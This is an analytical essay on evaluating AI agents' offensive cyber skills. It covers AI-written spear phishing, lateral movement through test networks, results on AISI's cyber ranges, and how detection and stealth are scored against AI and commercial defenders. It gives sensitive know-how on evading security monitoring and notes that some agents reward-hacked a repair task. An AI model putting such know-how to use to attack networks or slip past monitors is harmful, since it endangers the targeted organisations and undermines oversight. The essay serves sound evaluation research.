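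That is probably too high. Only people with public information about them could get a personalised email, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. The study also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The rates below are shares of delivered emails, and two of them are averages over subgroups.

| Email | People with public information | People without |
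| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by a human | 24.2% | Not sent |
| Personalised by AI | 10.4% | Not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by a human | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information about them, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, which is smaller than the headline figure. It is unclear why people without public information clicked less. Some of their accounts may have been inactive, which a click rate can't show.

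The human's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, though with 24 clicks out of 99, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. In generic phishing the two were about equal. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had already compared AI-written and human-written emails that appear to come from inside the organisation, in an experiment with roughly 9,000 university employees. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI's emails could match the human's. The human advantage in 2026 therefore seems to lie in choosing and using personal details. It may not last, because the AI models were small even for their time, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few volunteers. All the staff had received a warning that phishing training was coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

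The AI's emails were least effective against the people it had the most information about. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked 12 to 13% of the time, compared with about 6% for people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the concrete facts in them. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

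*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 180 American workers judged AI-written phishing emails containing increasing amounts of detail about their own jobs. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9%, when the AI was given only the workplace, to 43.0%, when it was also given a coworker and a shared project. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because the workers supplied the details themselves and nearly all of them were presumably true. Even so, about a third of the clearly positive or negative comments participants made on personalisation were negative, usually because something didn't fit their real work. A longer profile from a web search provides more facts to use, but it is also more likely to contain an error.

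Francia and colleagues did not deceive anyone, so they could show each person eight emails and collect 1,436 ratings. However, they measured only what people said they would do. Almost a third said they would open even the least personal email, which they knew to be phishing, so the percentages do not predict real clicks. The differences between the percentages are more informative. Sending such personal deceptions to real workplaces would have put people at risk, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a similar ethical reason for measuring how suspicious emails look instead of whether they work.

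### What attackers ask AI for, and what tests leave out

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had collected from over 20 countries. For reconnaissance, people asked about a target's infrastructure and staff, and about published vulnerabilities. For initial access, their requests included more persuasive business emails. The records don't show whether the AI's answers helped the attackers.

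Rodriguez and colleagues used the records and a survey about effort to decide what to test. In the survey, ten Google security experts estimated how much effort a typical specialist at the company would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including Stuxnet and the Equifax breach. Reconnaissance took at least a tenth of the total effort in seven of the 13 attacks, and 19% on average. Only weaponization took a larger share, at 36%. Delivery, which includes sending phishing emails, averaged 8%. If these estimates are roughly right, AI that did reconnaissance well would save attackers a lot of work.

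Rodriguez and colleagues describe gaps in tests of evasion and persistence. They also consider reconnaissance inside a network important to measure, but say that earlier work had not strictly overlooked it. Their evidence that tests neglect the early stages of an attack is therefore weaker than their evidence about the later ones.

All 50 of their challenges, including those on reconnaissance, use a flag to score the agent. In the network of 50 machines, an agent that finds 45 has a 90% chance of finding the one that holds a randomly placed flag. It would then pass, and the result would not record that it had missed five machines. To measure completeness, a designer could put a different flag on every machine and count how many the agent returns.

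Phishing comes first in their list of attack types, but none of their 32 sample challenges appears to involve deceiving a person. The delivery challenges cover technical methods such as cross-site scripting, which a program can check by looking for the flag. A realistic phishing challenge would need human recipients, an ethics review and weeks of waiting each time a new model came out.

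## Moving through a network

An attacker might control one employee's computer and want the company's customer database. The attacker collects passwords and other means of access from that computer, uses them to log in to more machines, and searches each new machine in the same way.

Nearly every move gives a clear result, in a real network as well as in a laboratory. But a successful login doesn't show whether the new machine is any closer to the database.

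A step check determines whether a single action had its intended effect, and a route check determines whether that action lies on a path to the objective. Lateral movement usually has good step checks, but a route check requires knowing how the network is connected, which the attacker is still learning.

### Five moves through a toy network

Suppose every machine an intruder enters holds three working passwords, each for a different machine they haven't visited yet. The customer database is on one of the 3^5 = 243 machines five moves away.

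With only step checks, the intruder may have to enter every machine to find the right one:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 logins.

With a route check, attackers would know after each login whether they were still on the path to the database. They would need at most three logins for each of the five moves, or 15 in total. In the longer search without this check, all 363 logins succeed, but only five are on the path.

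Most real networks are easier to move through than this. Several routes often lead to the same machine, and server names suggest where to look. An intruder can also work backwards by finding out who administers the database, then looking for that person's computer. These clues give the intruder a weak check on whether a route is right. They can mislead, since a server called "customers" may hold an abandoned copy or be a honeypot. Opening the database proves that the whole route works, but only after the intruder has made the wasted logins.

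### Errors over 32 steps

Intruders also fail at individual steps, and even a small failure rate matters on a long route. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and a single failure ends the attack, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.97^32 ≈ 38%.

Now suppose the intruder notices every failure and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.03² = 0.09% of the time. The chance for the whole attack becomes

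(1 − 0.03²)^32 ≈ 97%.

The intruder would need to succeed 99.9% of the time at each step to do as well without retries. The benefit of retrying depends on how many failures the check at each step catches.

| Failures that the intruder notices and retries once | Chance that all 32 steps succeed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 89% |
| All | 97% |

When a check wrongly reports a failure, the intruder usually only has to repeat a step. Wrongly reporting a success is worse, because the intruder carries on without something they need. They may discover several steps later that a password they thought they had doesn't work, and then have to find out which earlier step went wrong.

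These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is rarely true in a real network. A login that fails because someone has changed the password will fail again. If second attempts work only half the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds falls from 97% to 62%, even if the intruder notices every failure. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for example by locking the account.

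Dependence between steps can help the intruder. If most failures come from an unstable connection to the first machine, they will fall in the same few runs, and the other runs will go well. In the extreme case, 3% of runs fail at every step and the other 97% complete every step without retries.

The average success rate can also hide one very hard step. If 31 steps always succeed and the last one works 4% of the time, the average is still 97%, but the whole attack succeeds only 4% of the time.

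### A check for every task

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) built an isolated Windows network in which an AI agent controls one machine and has to read a protected file on another. They divided one scenario into nine tasks and a harder one, with more machines between the two, into ten. Each task has a check for whether the agent completed it.

Each task has a validation signal, a visible fact that shows the task is done. For example, one task is complete when a program is running under the administrator's account, and another when the agent has read a protected file. An AI judge compares the results of the agent's actions with the signal and returns "met" or "unmet" along with a reason.

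Some agents followed a plan written by experts, some divided the objective into tasks themselves, and some also had to learn about the network on their own. The table shows how many tasks each completed.

| Scenario and way of working | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier, experts' plan | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Easier, own plan | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
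| Easier, fully autonomous | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 11 |
| Harder, experts' plan | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Harder, own plan | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |
| Harder, fully autonomous | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 11 |

Each entry is the best of several runs, so a typical run would have done worse. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

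Three models completed the entire easier scenario when given an expert's plan, so they could evidently carry out every step, and part of their trouble without the plan was knowing which steps to take. This explains the harder scenario less well, because no model got past six of the ten tasks even with a plan. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often carrying out and verifying steps that depend on each other, rather than planning.

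Outside help also made a large difference in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models.

Scores are hard to compare between agents that made their own plans, because each agent decided what its tasks were. An agent that wrote twenty easy tasks could score better than one that wrote ten hard ones.

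The scores also don't show whether the agent reached the file, because a list of tasks describes only one route to it. In the easier scenario, Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks it had set itself. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, but found another way in and read the protected file. Sonnet 4.5, working fully autonomously, completed 16 of its 20 tasks, but the four it missed included getting to the target.

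### Mistakes by the judge and the agents

For the runs that used an expert's plan, Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict against the log of what had happened and confirmed that the verdicts matched the intended criteria. Yet they describe the judge as prone to false rejections and to accepting weak evidence, and they give no rate for either error. Their audit left out the runs in which agents made their own plans, where a poorly written criterion could cause wrong verdicts even from a reliable judge.

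The judge also used the same model as the agent in each run, so it could repeat the agent's mistakes, as could the auditor in *Automation-Exploit*.

Some rejections came from a lack of evidence. In one run, an agent needed nine attempts to set up a remote connection to a machine, partly because its output did not show clearly enough that the connection existed. The task took 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). If the connection already existed after an earlier attempt, the later attempts were unnecessary but otherwise harmless.

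Accepting a step as successful on weak evidence is more dangerous. Mamun and colleagues warn that superficial output can mislead both the judge and the agent. For example, a program that searches for passwords may start without an error but find none. An agent that checks only whether the program started will conclude that the step worked.

A correct verdict helps only if the agent acts on it. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on a single task looking for credentials. The judge marked the credential tasks as unmet, but the agent carried on as if it had the access it needed and tried an earlier administrator password on other machines. The password was not valid on the new target, and the run ended without reaching the objective.

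Other agents kept repeating the same failure. One tried 15 times to obtain the administrator's credentials, using about 260,000 tokens, and the judge never found evidence of success. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of working, all 15 would fail only about 3.5% of the time, so the attempts probably failed for a shared reason. Mamun and colleagues saw several loops in which successive attempts differed only superficially. Detecting a failure improves the odds only if the agent then tries something sufficiently different.

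### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The objective is to copy sensitive data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In cyber ranges like this one, AISI arranges the vulnerabilities into a chain, so the designers know a route from the first machine to the last.

This gives them a check on their route that a real attacker doesn't have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones and that a run earns credit for each one it reaches. The score therefore records partial progress, as ExploitBench's tiers do.

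In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps per run. Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average to 22 steps. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and the other seven runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from those three runs.

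Some steps also seem much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, a 30% completion rate would require about 96.3% success on each step, and the unfinished runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. They actually reached about 18, so the hardest steps probably come later in the chain, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

A run didn't have to end at its first failure. AISI found that models got further when allowed to process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. The agents could presumably use some of that allowance to retry failed steps. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

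Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview did better in later tests, finishing 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 is only weak evidence of improvement. If its true success rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the later test about 18% of the time.

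Another of AISI's ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers. In the later tests, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

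GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, so the range no longer separates the strongest models well. The range is also a small, weakly defended network.

A planted chain also makes the search easier. The designers of such a range put most of its weaknesses there as steps on the route, so an agent that finds one is probably on the right path. Passing the check for a step is therefore also fairly good evidence that the route is right. In a real company's network, many weaknesses are accidental and lead nowhere.

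### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the set-up, drawing on AISI's technical report. The company in the range has three separate Windows environments, for its corporate, management and research systems. Administrators do sensitive work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the computers run security software.

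The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network, but without a login to the company's Windows systems. It receives only an objective. To succeed, it must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account of the research systems.

The hash works much like a flag, so checking the final objective is simple. Building a check for the route is much harder, because designers can't list the steps in advance unless they have planned the route.

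AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models reached the objective in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
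| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, using the same formula as for exploit reliability. On a 32-step route, that would require each step, including any retries, to succeed at least 99.2% of the time. The routes through Zero Energy may have been shorter, but the models must still have been very good at avoiding failures or recovering from them.

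Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, so its result on the hardened network suggests that getting through a chain of planted weaknesses doesn't guarantee success where no such chain exists. AISI both left out the planted route and strengthened the defences, so the comparison can't show how much each change added to the difficulty.

Sol's failures show a limit of that model under the test conditions, because the Astra runs showed that a way through the network existed. Without the Astra runs, Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret. When a range has no planted route, an agent may fail because the network is secure rather than because it missed a way through.

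According to Zorz, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Experimenting may be how the models managed without a reliable route check, because an experiment can show whether an idea is promising before the agent builds a long attack on it.

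### An unintended way in

The agents started from a better position than AISI had planned, because a mistake in the range's router configuration let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage Windows logins, without first taking over any outward-facing machine.

Like a flag, the hash doesn't show how the agent got in. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can defeat hardened services that they can reach, but weaker evidence that they can break into such a network from outside. Real companies also misconfigure routers, but a test with a misconfigured router measures something different from the test AISI designed.

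AISI had to switch off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. This may have made credentials easier to steal. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

The network was also small, with no cloud login services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a real company. Some of these differences could have made the test harder, since forgotten machines and careless users often give intruders an easier way in.

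The lack of responding defenders matters more for the chain calculation. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to stop the attack. An agent could therefore experiment for 15 or 40 hours and learn from most of its failures. In a company with an active security team, a failed step might lead the team to disconnect a machine or change a password. The agent would then have fewer retries, and each would be less likely to work.

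## Staying unnoticed

Staying unnoticed has the weakest success check in the field of any stage. An intruder can see whether a login worked, but not whether a defender noticed it. The intruder stays unnoticed if nobody looks at the strange login, or if somebody looks and sees nothing wrong. The defender holds the evidence that would show whether this happened, such as alerts and messages between analysts.

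Retries don't help an intruder stay unnoticed either. In the 32-step attack, retrying failed steps raised the chance of success from 38% to 97%. If instead every step works but has a 3% chance of causing an alert, the chance of completing all 32 without an alert is again 38%. Retries can't raise that chance, because the intruder can't undo an alert and each retry is another action that might cause one.

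### What a quiet day shows

Usually an intruder's only sign of having been noticed is a visible reaction, such as the defender disconnecting a machine or closing an account. Suppose there is an even chance that the defender has noticed the intruder, and that a defender who has noticed has a 30% chance of reacting visibly within a day. A defender who hasn't noticed doesn't react.

Out of 100 such intrusions, the defender has noticed 50, and 15 of those lead to a visible reaction within the day. That leaves 85 quiet cases, and in 35 of them the defender knows. After a silent day, the chance that the defender has noticed is therefore

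0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

A day of silence has lowered the chance that the defender has noticed the intruder only from 50% to 41%. Further silent days may lower it more, depending on why the defender is quiet. Some defenders have noticed but not yet reacted, while others wait on purpose to learn how far the intruder has got before removing them from every machine at once. The intruder may also keep working, which gives the defender new opportunities to notice. The table shows three versions of the example, all starting from an even chance.

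| Silent days | Defenders who know react with a 30% chance each day | 40% of defenders who know only watch | As in the first version, but the intruder keeps working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 47% |
| 2 | 33% | 35% | 45% |
| 7 | 8% | 29% | 37% |
| 30 | About 0% | 29% | 33% |

In the middle version, the defenders who don't just watch have a 50% chance of reacting each day, so the overall chance of a reaction on the first day is still 30%. In the last version, a defender who hasn't noticed the intruder has a 10% chance of doing so each day. After a month of silence, the intruder is almost certainly unnoticed in the first version, but in the other two there is still about a one-in-three chance that the defender has noticed. The intruder can't tell from the silence which version applies.

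A visible reaction isn't conclusive either, because accounts and machines also go offline for ordinary reasons. If that happens on 5% of days, an intruder who sees one go offline on the first day can be about 87% sure that the defender has noticed.

Someone other than the target may notice an attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign from September 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign and judged it to be the work of a Chinese state-sponsored group. Even if the attackers could have read every alert at their targets, they might not have learned that Anthropic was watching.

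Researchers can study only the intrusions that somebody noticed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that policymakers have no empirical basis for assessing the threat from AI attackers, and recommend honeypots, decoy systems that would attract AI agents and show how they behave. But a honeypot can't show how often agents escape notice on an ordinary network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so its owner can treat every visit as suspicious.

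### Counting alerts in a laboratory

In a laboratory, the tester controls both the attacker and the defender, so a program can match the attacker's record of its actions with the defender's logs, by computer and time, and count the alerts.

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions over two hours. The security software raises alerts on three of them, the first after 50 minutes, and also raises seven alerts about ordinary activity. This run supports several different scores:

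- The software detected 7.5% of the agent's actions.
- It detected the attack, since one alert is enough.
- The time to detection was 50 minutes.
- The precision of the alerts, meaning the share that concerned an attack, was 30%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of AI in alert handling, warns against confusing precision with the share of attacks that defenders handle. A precision of 97% means that 97% of the alerts reaching analysts concern an attack. The study's time to detection also includes delays in delivering and processing the alert, which a tester would miss by using only the time of the attacker's action.

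Matching alerts to actions is difficult even with open logs. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attack tool against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product that monitors computers and can block suspicious activity. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the attack tool.

In the runs before anyone adjusted the defences, the product detected 96% to 100% of the events in a merged attack timeline but stopped only 0% to 3%. This attacker would get a very low stealth score if the score were based on alerts, but a very high one if it were based on blocked actions. The detection figure may overstate how much of the attacker's activity the product detected, because the events in the timeline are not the same as the attacker's actions. One baseline run has 3,479 events, but the attacker took only about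 2,388 actions across all 20 runs.

In the product's logs, a rule meant to catch password theft fired 55 times, mostly on normal Windows activity, so counting those alerts would have credited the product with detections it hadn't made. The attack tool recorded 15 actions that the product had apparently stopped, but two of them were missing from the product's logs. Some alerts appeared with the wrong time because the product groups repeated events by the hour. For two rules that Prinos and Brush examined, the median gap between action and alert was between 8 and 24 minutes. A program that accepted only alerts within a minute of the action would have found no detections by either rule.

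Earlier runs also affected later ones. Alerts built up and raised the product's risk estimate, so it shut down later attacks before they had produced much data. Prinos and Brush began clearing old alerts between runs, but they had to lift one kind of restriction by hand. A test of stealth therefore needs to clear the product's alerts and restrictions as well as reset the machines.

### What the score leaves out

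An automatic score would count an alert as a detection, but the intruder who triggered it may well remain unnoticed because security teams receive so many irrelevant alerts. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks.

Whether someone acts on the alert depends on who reads it. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) used the results of one simulated attack on commercial security products to calculate how likely defenders of different skill would be to detect each step. Less skilled defenders could use only the most specific alerts, while experts could also interpret vague ones, so the same alerts produced different chances of detection. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response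 Agents* (2026), human operators avoided false alerts better than any of the automated defenders.

Defenders also know what is normal in their own network. A login at three in the morning is routine at a hospital but strange at a dentist's office. Many test networks have no employees, so there is little normal activity to compare an intruder's with. The same 2026 study ran its tests with and without simulated users to see how much this matters. Monitoring software also differs in what it flags as unusual, as the two systems in AISI's cloud exercise did.

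The defences may also change during or after the test, so an intruder's score could be badly out of date within two days. Prinos and Brush ran the same attack tool on the same lab on 18 May and again on 20 May, without changing any settings. The product's own AI blocked 111 actions in the first run and 991 in the second, including kinds of action it had not blocked before.

Finally, a test ends after hours or days, so its automatic score would count an intruder as unnoticed even if a company could discover the intrusion months later, perhaps by searching its old logs for a warning sign it has only just learned about.

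### Attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) measured stealth directly. In 20 runs, AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a company or military network while an AI defender watched. Each attacker imitated one of five known hacking groups. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one. It had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

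The stealth score was the time from the attacker's first action to the first detection. These are the results on the company network, with one run for each combination.

| Group imitated | Opus 4.6 defender: first detection | Machines lost | alias2-mini defender: first detection | Machines lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT28 | 30 minutes | 6 | 8 minutes | 12 |
| APT29 | 2 hours | 3 | 35 minutes | 6 |
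| APT41 | 21 minutes | 4 | Never | 11 |
| APT44 | 49 minutes | 2 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Lazarus Group | Never | 8 | Never | 10 |

The score evidently depends on the defender as well as the attacker. The agent imitating APT41 lasted 21 minutes against one defender and the whole session against the other. Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome. The defender that noticed its attacker after eight minutes still lost all 12 machines. On the military network, the attackers got almost nowhere whether or not the defender noticed them, because the network's separate segments held them back. The researchers also conclude that the most useful thing a defender did was change preset passwords beforehand.

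The average detection time is hard to calculate because some attacks were never detected. Across both networks, 13 runs have a detection time, and these average about 44 minutes. In four others the defender never detected the attacker, according to the table of results, although the text gives the number as three. The remaining three runs have no usable figure. The 44-minute average leaves out the undetected runs, which were the attackers' best results. If each of the four counts as at least five and a half hours, the average rises to at least 111 minutes. The median changes much less, from 30 minutes to 35.

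The definition of detection also favors the defender, because it counts a log entry even if the defender doesn't act on it. The same AI model drafted the timelines from the logs, and a person reviewed them. Above all, none of the attackers tried to hide in the usual ways, even when imitating groups known for doing so. These times are therefore a poor guide to how long a careful intruder would stay unnoticed.

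*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of machines lost by 45%.

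This comparison is a good measure of how much a defender helps, but it can't isolate stealth. The defenders strengthened the networks as well as watching them, so an attacker could fail without being noticed. An attacker could also succeed despite being detected. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did, but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

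*BlueSTAR* (2026) proposes a score for how soon and how tightly a defender contains the attacker. The score compares each run with one that has no defender, and deducts up to 20% for a clumsy response such as disconnecting every machine. It is more informative than checking whether the network is clean at the end. But a defender who notices the attacker immediately and chooses to watch would presumably score no better at first than one who has noticed nothing.

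### Scoring stealth without a defender

A cheaper method is to have a judge read the record of what the agent did. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested eight AI models on 14 small hacking tasks, and three AI judges compared each record with written rules for discreet work. A run passed if the agent solved the task and at least two judges found no stealth failure. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 53.8% of its runs.

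That figure combines hacking skill with stealth. The last column below separates them by including only runs in which the agent solved the task.

| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved and judged stealthy | Share of solved runs judged stealthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 95 | 63 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 44 | 24 | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 115 | 47 | 40 | 85% |

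Trinity Large, which tied for last place on the main score, has the highest share here. But 33 of its 40 passes came from four tasks that the other models usually passed too, so it isn't necessarily stealthier. On four other tasks, no model passed any run. The choice of tasks greatly affects the result.

Dawson and Wood didn't ask the agents to be stealthy, so the scores reflect the agents' default behavior more than their ability to hide. Each pair of the three AI judges agreed in 90% to 94% of cases, but no human experts checked the verdicts, and AI judges can easily make the same mistake. All three were also among the eight models tested.

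More fundamentally, the tests had no defender. The judges saw everything the agent did and decided whether it looked careless. A real defender sees only part of an attacker's activity and may miss an obvious blunder, or may notice a harmless-looking action because nobody in that company ever does it.

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used real security products but counted a run as a pass if the product didn't stop the agent's program, even if the product raised an alert. By this measure, 71 of 90 runs passed.

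### The case for defenders who respond

Much of the published evidence about AI attacks comes from networks where being noticed had no consequences. In April 2026, AISI said that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, but Zero Energy, the hardened range that followed, still had nobody to respond.

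If a test doesn't penalise alerts, an agent that scans everything gets the same credit for reaching the objective as one that works discreetly, so the fastest method is best even if it's conspicuous. Such a test may overstate what the agent could do against a watchful defender, but it could also understate the agent's stealth, since the agent had no reason to try. Irregular scores evasion separately, but on self-contained tasks rather than whole attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

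In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue for active defenders. In an earlier RAND study, people with up to eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

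Tests with passive targets are therefore losing their ability to distinguish between strong models. Sperisen and colleagues add that such tests leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They conclude that future tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that these tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Testing five attacking models against four defenders, with ten six-hour runs for each pair, takes 1,200 hours on the range. Human defenders also remember earlier attacks, just as employees remember the last phishing test. An AI defender can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but the result still depends on which model is defending. On the company network used by Balassone and colleagues, the same attacking model took over 4.6 machines on average against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini.

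## The argument that AI masters checkable stages first

The expectation that AI will master memory errors and exploits long before stealth is a special case of a broader claim. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", which he calls verifier's law. The law implies that AI will eventually do every solvable task that is easy to check, and Wei expects AI to be much smarter at these tasks than at others.

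Wei lists five properties that make a task easy for AI to learn. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Anthropic's graded crash test has nearly all of these properties, while stealth in a real network has perhaps only the first.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which were easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Few well-known benchmarks could therefore have shown AI failing at a task that is hard to check. The record supports the claim that AI does well where checks are good, but it is much weaker evidence of how AI does elsewhere.

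The security researcher Sean Heelan applies a similar idea to the stages of an attack in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026). He had agents running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. They produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six. Heelan concludes that if an agent can search for solutions to a task without help and has a fast, accurate way to check them without a human, computing power rather than the number of skilled hackers will limit how much of that task an organisation can do. He considers exploit building the ideal example of such a task.

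He is less sure about initial access through an exploit, lateral movement, keeping access and stealing data. For these stages, an agent has to do part of its search inside the target's network, where one wrong action can end the operation.

Spelled out for cyberattacks, the argument has four premises:

1. Training by reward and repeated sampling both need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.
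2. The stages of an attack differ in checkability.
3. Skill gained on checked tasks carries over only partly to unchecked ones.
4. Lab checks stand in well enough for success in the field.

### Telling good attempts from bad

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes large-scale training of this kind. The model attempts each task 16 times, and in the simplest version the training signal for each attempt is its score minus the average score for that task.

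Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each success a signal of +0.75 and each failure a signal of −0.25. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens even with a perfect check if the task is so hard that the model never succeeds.

Random errors in the check slow learning without stopping it. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, successes still score 0.9 on average and failures 0.1. Errors that the model can cause are worse, because training makes them more common. For example, some of Xiaomi's agents were asked to repair a program and instead downloaded a newer version that already contained the fix.

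Each training step uses 1,568 tasks and produces about 25,000 attempts. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, judging a single step would take about 4,200 hours.

Repeated sampling also needs a check, to identify which attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. Without a check, an attempt chosen at random from those 300 still has only a 1% chance of being a success.

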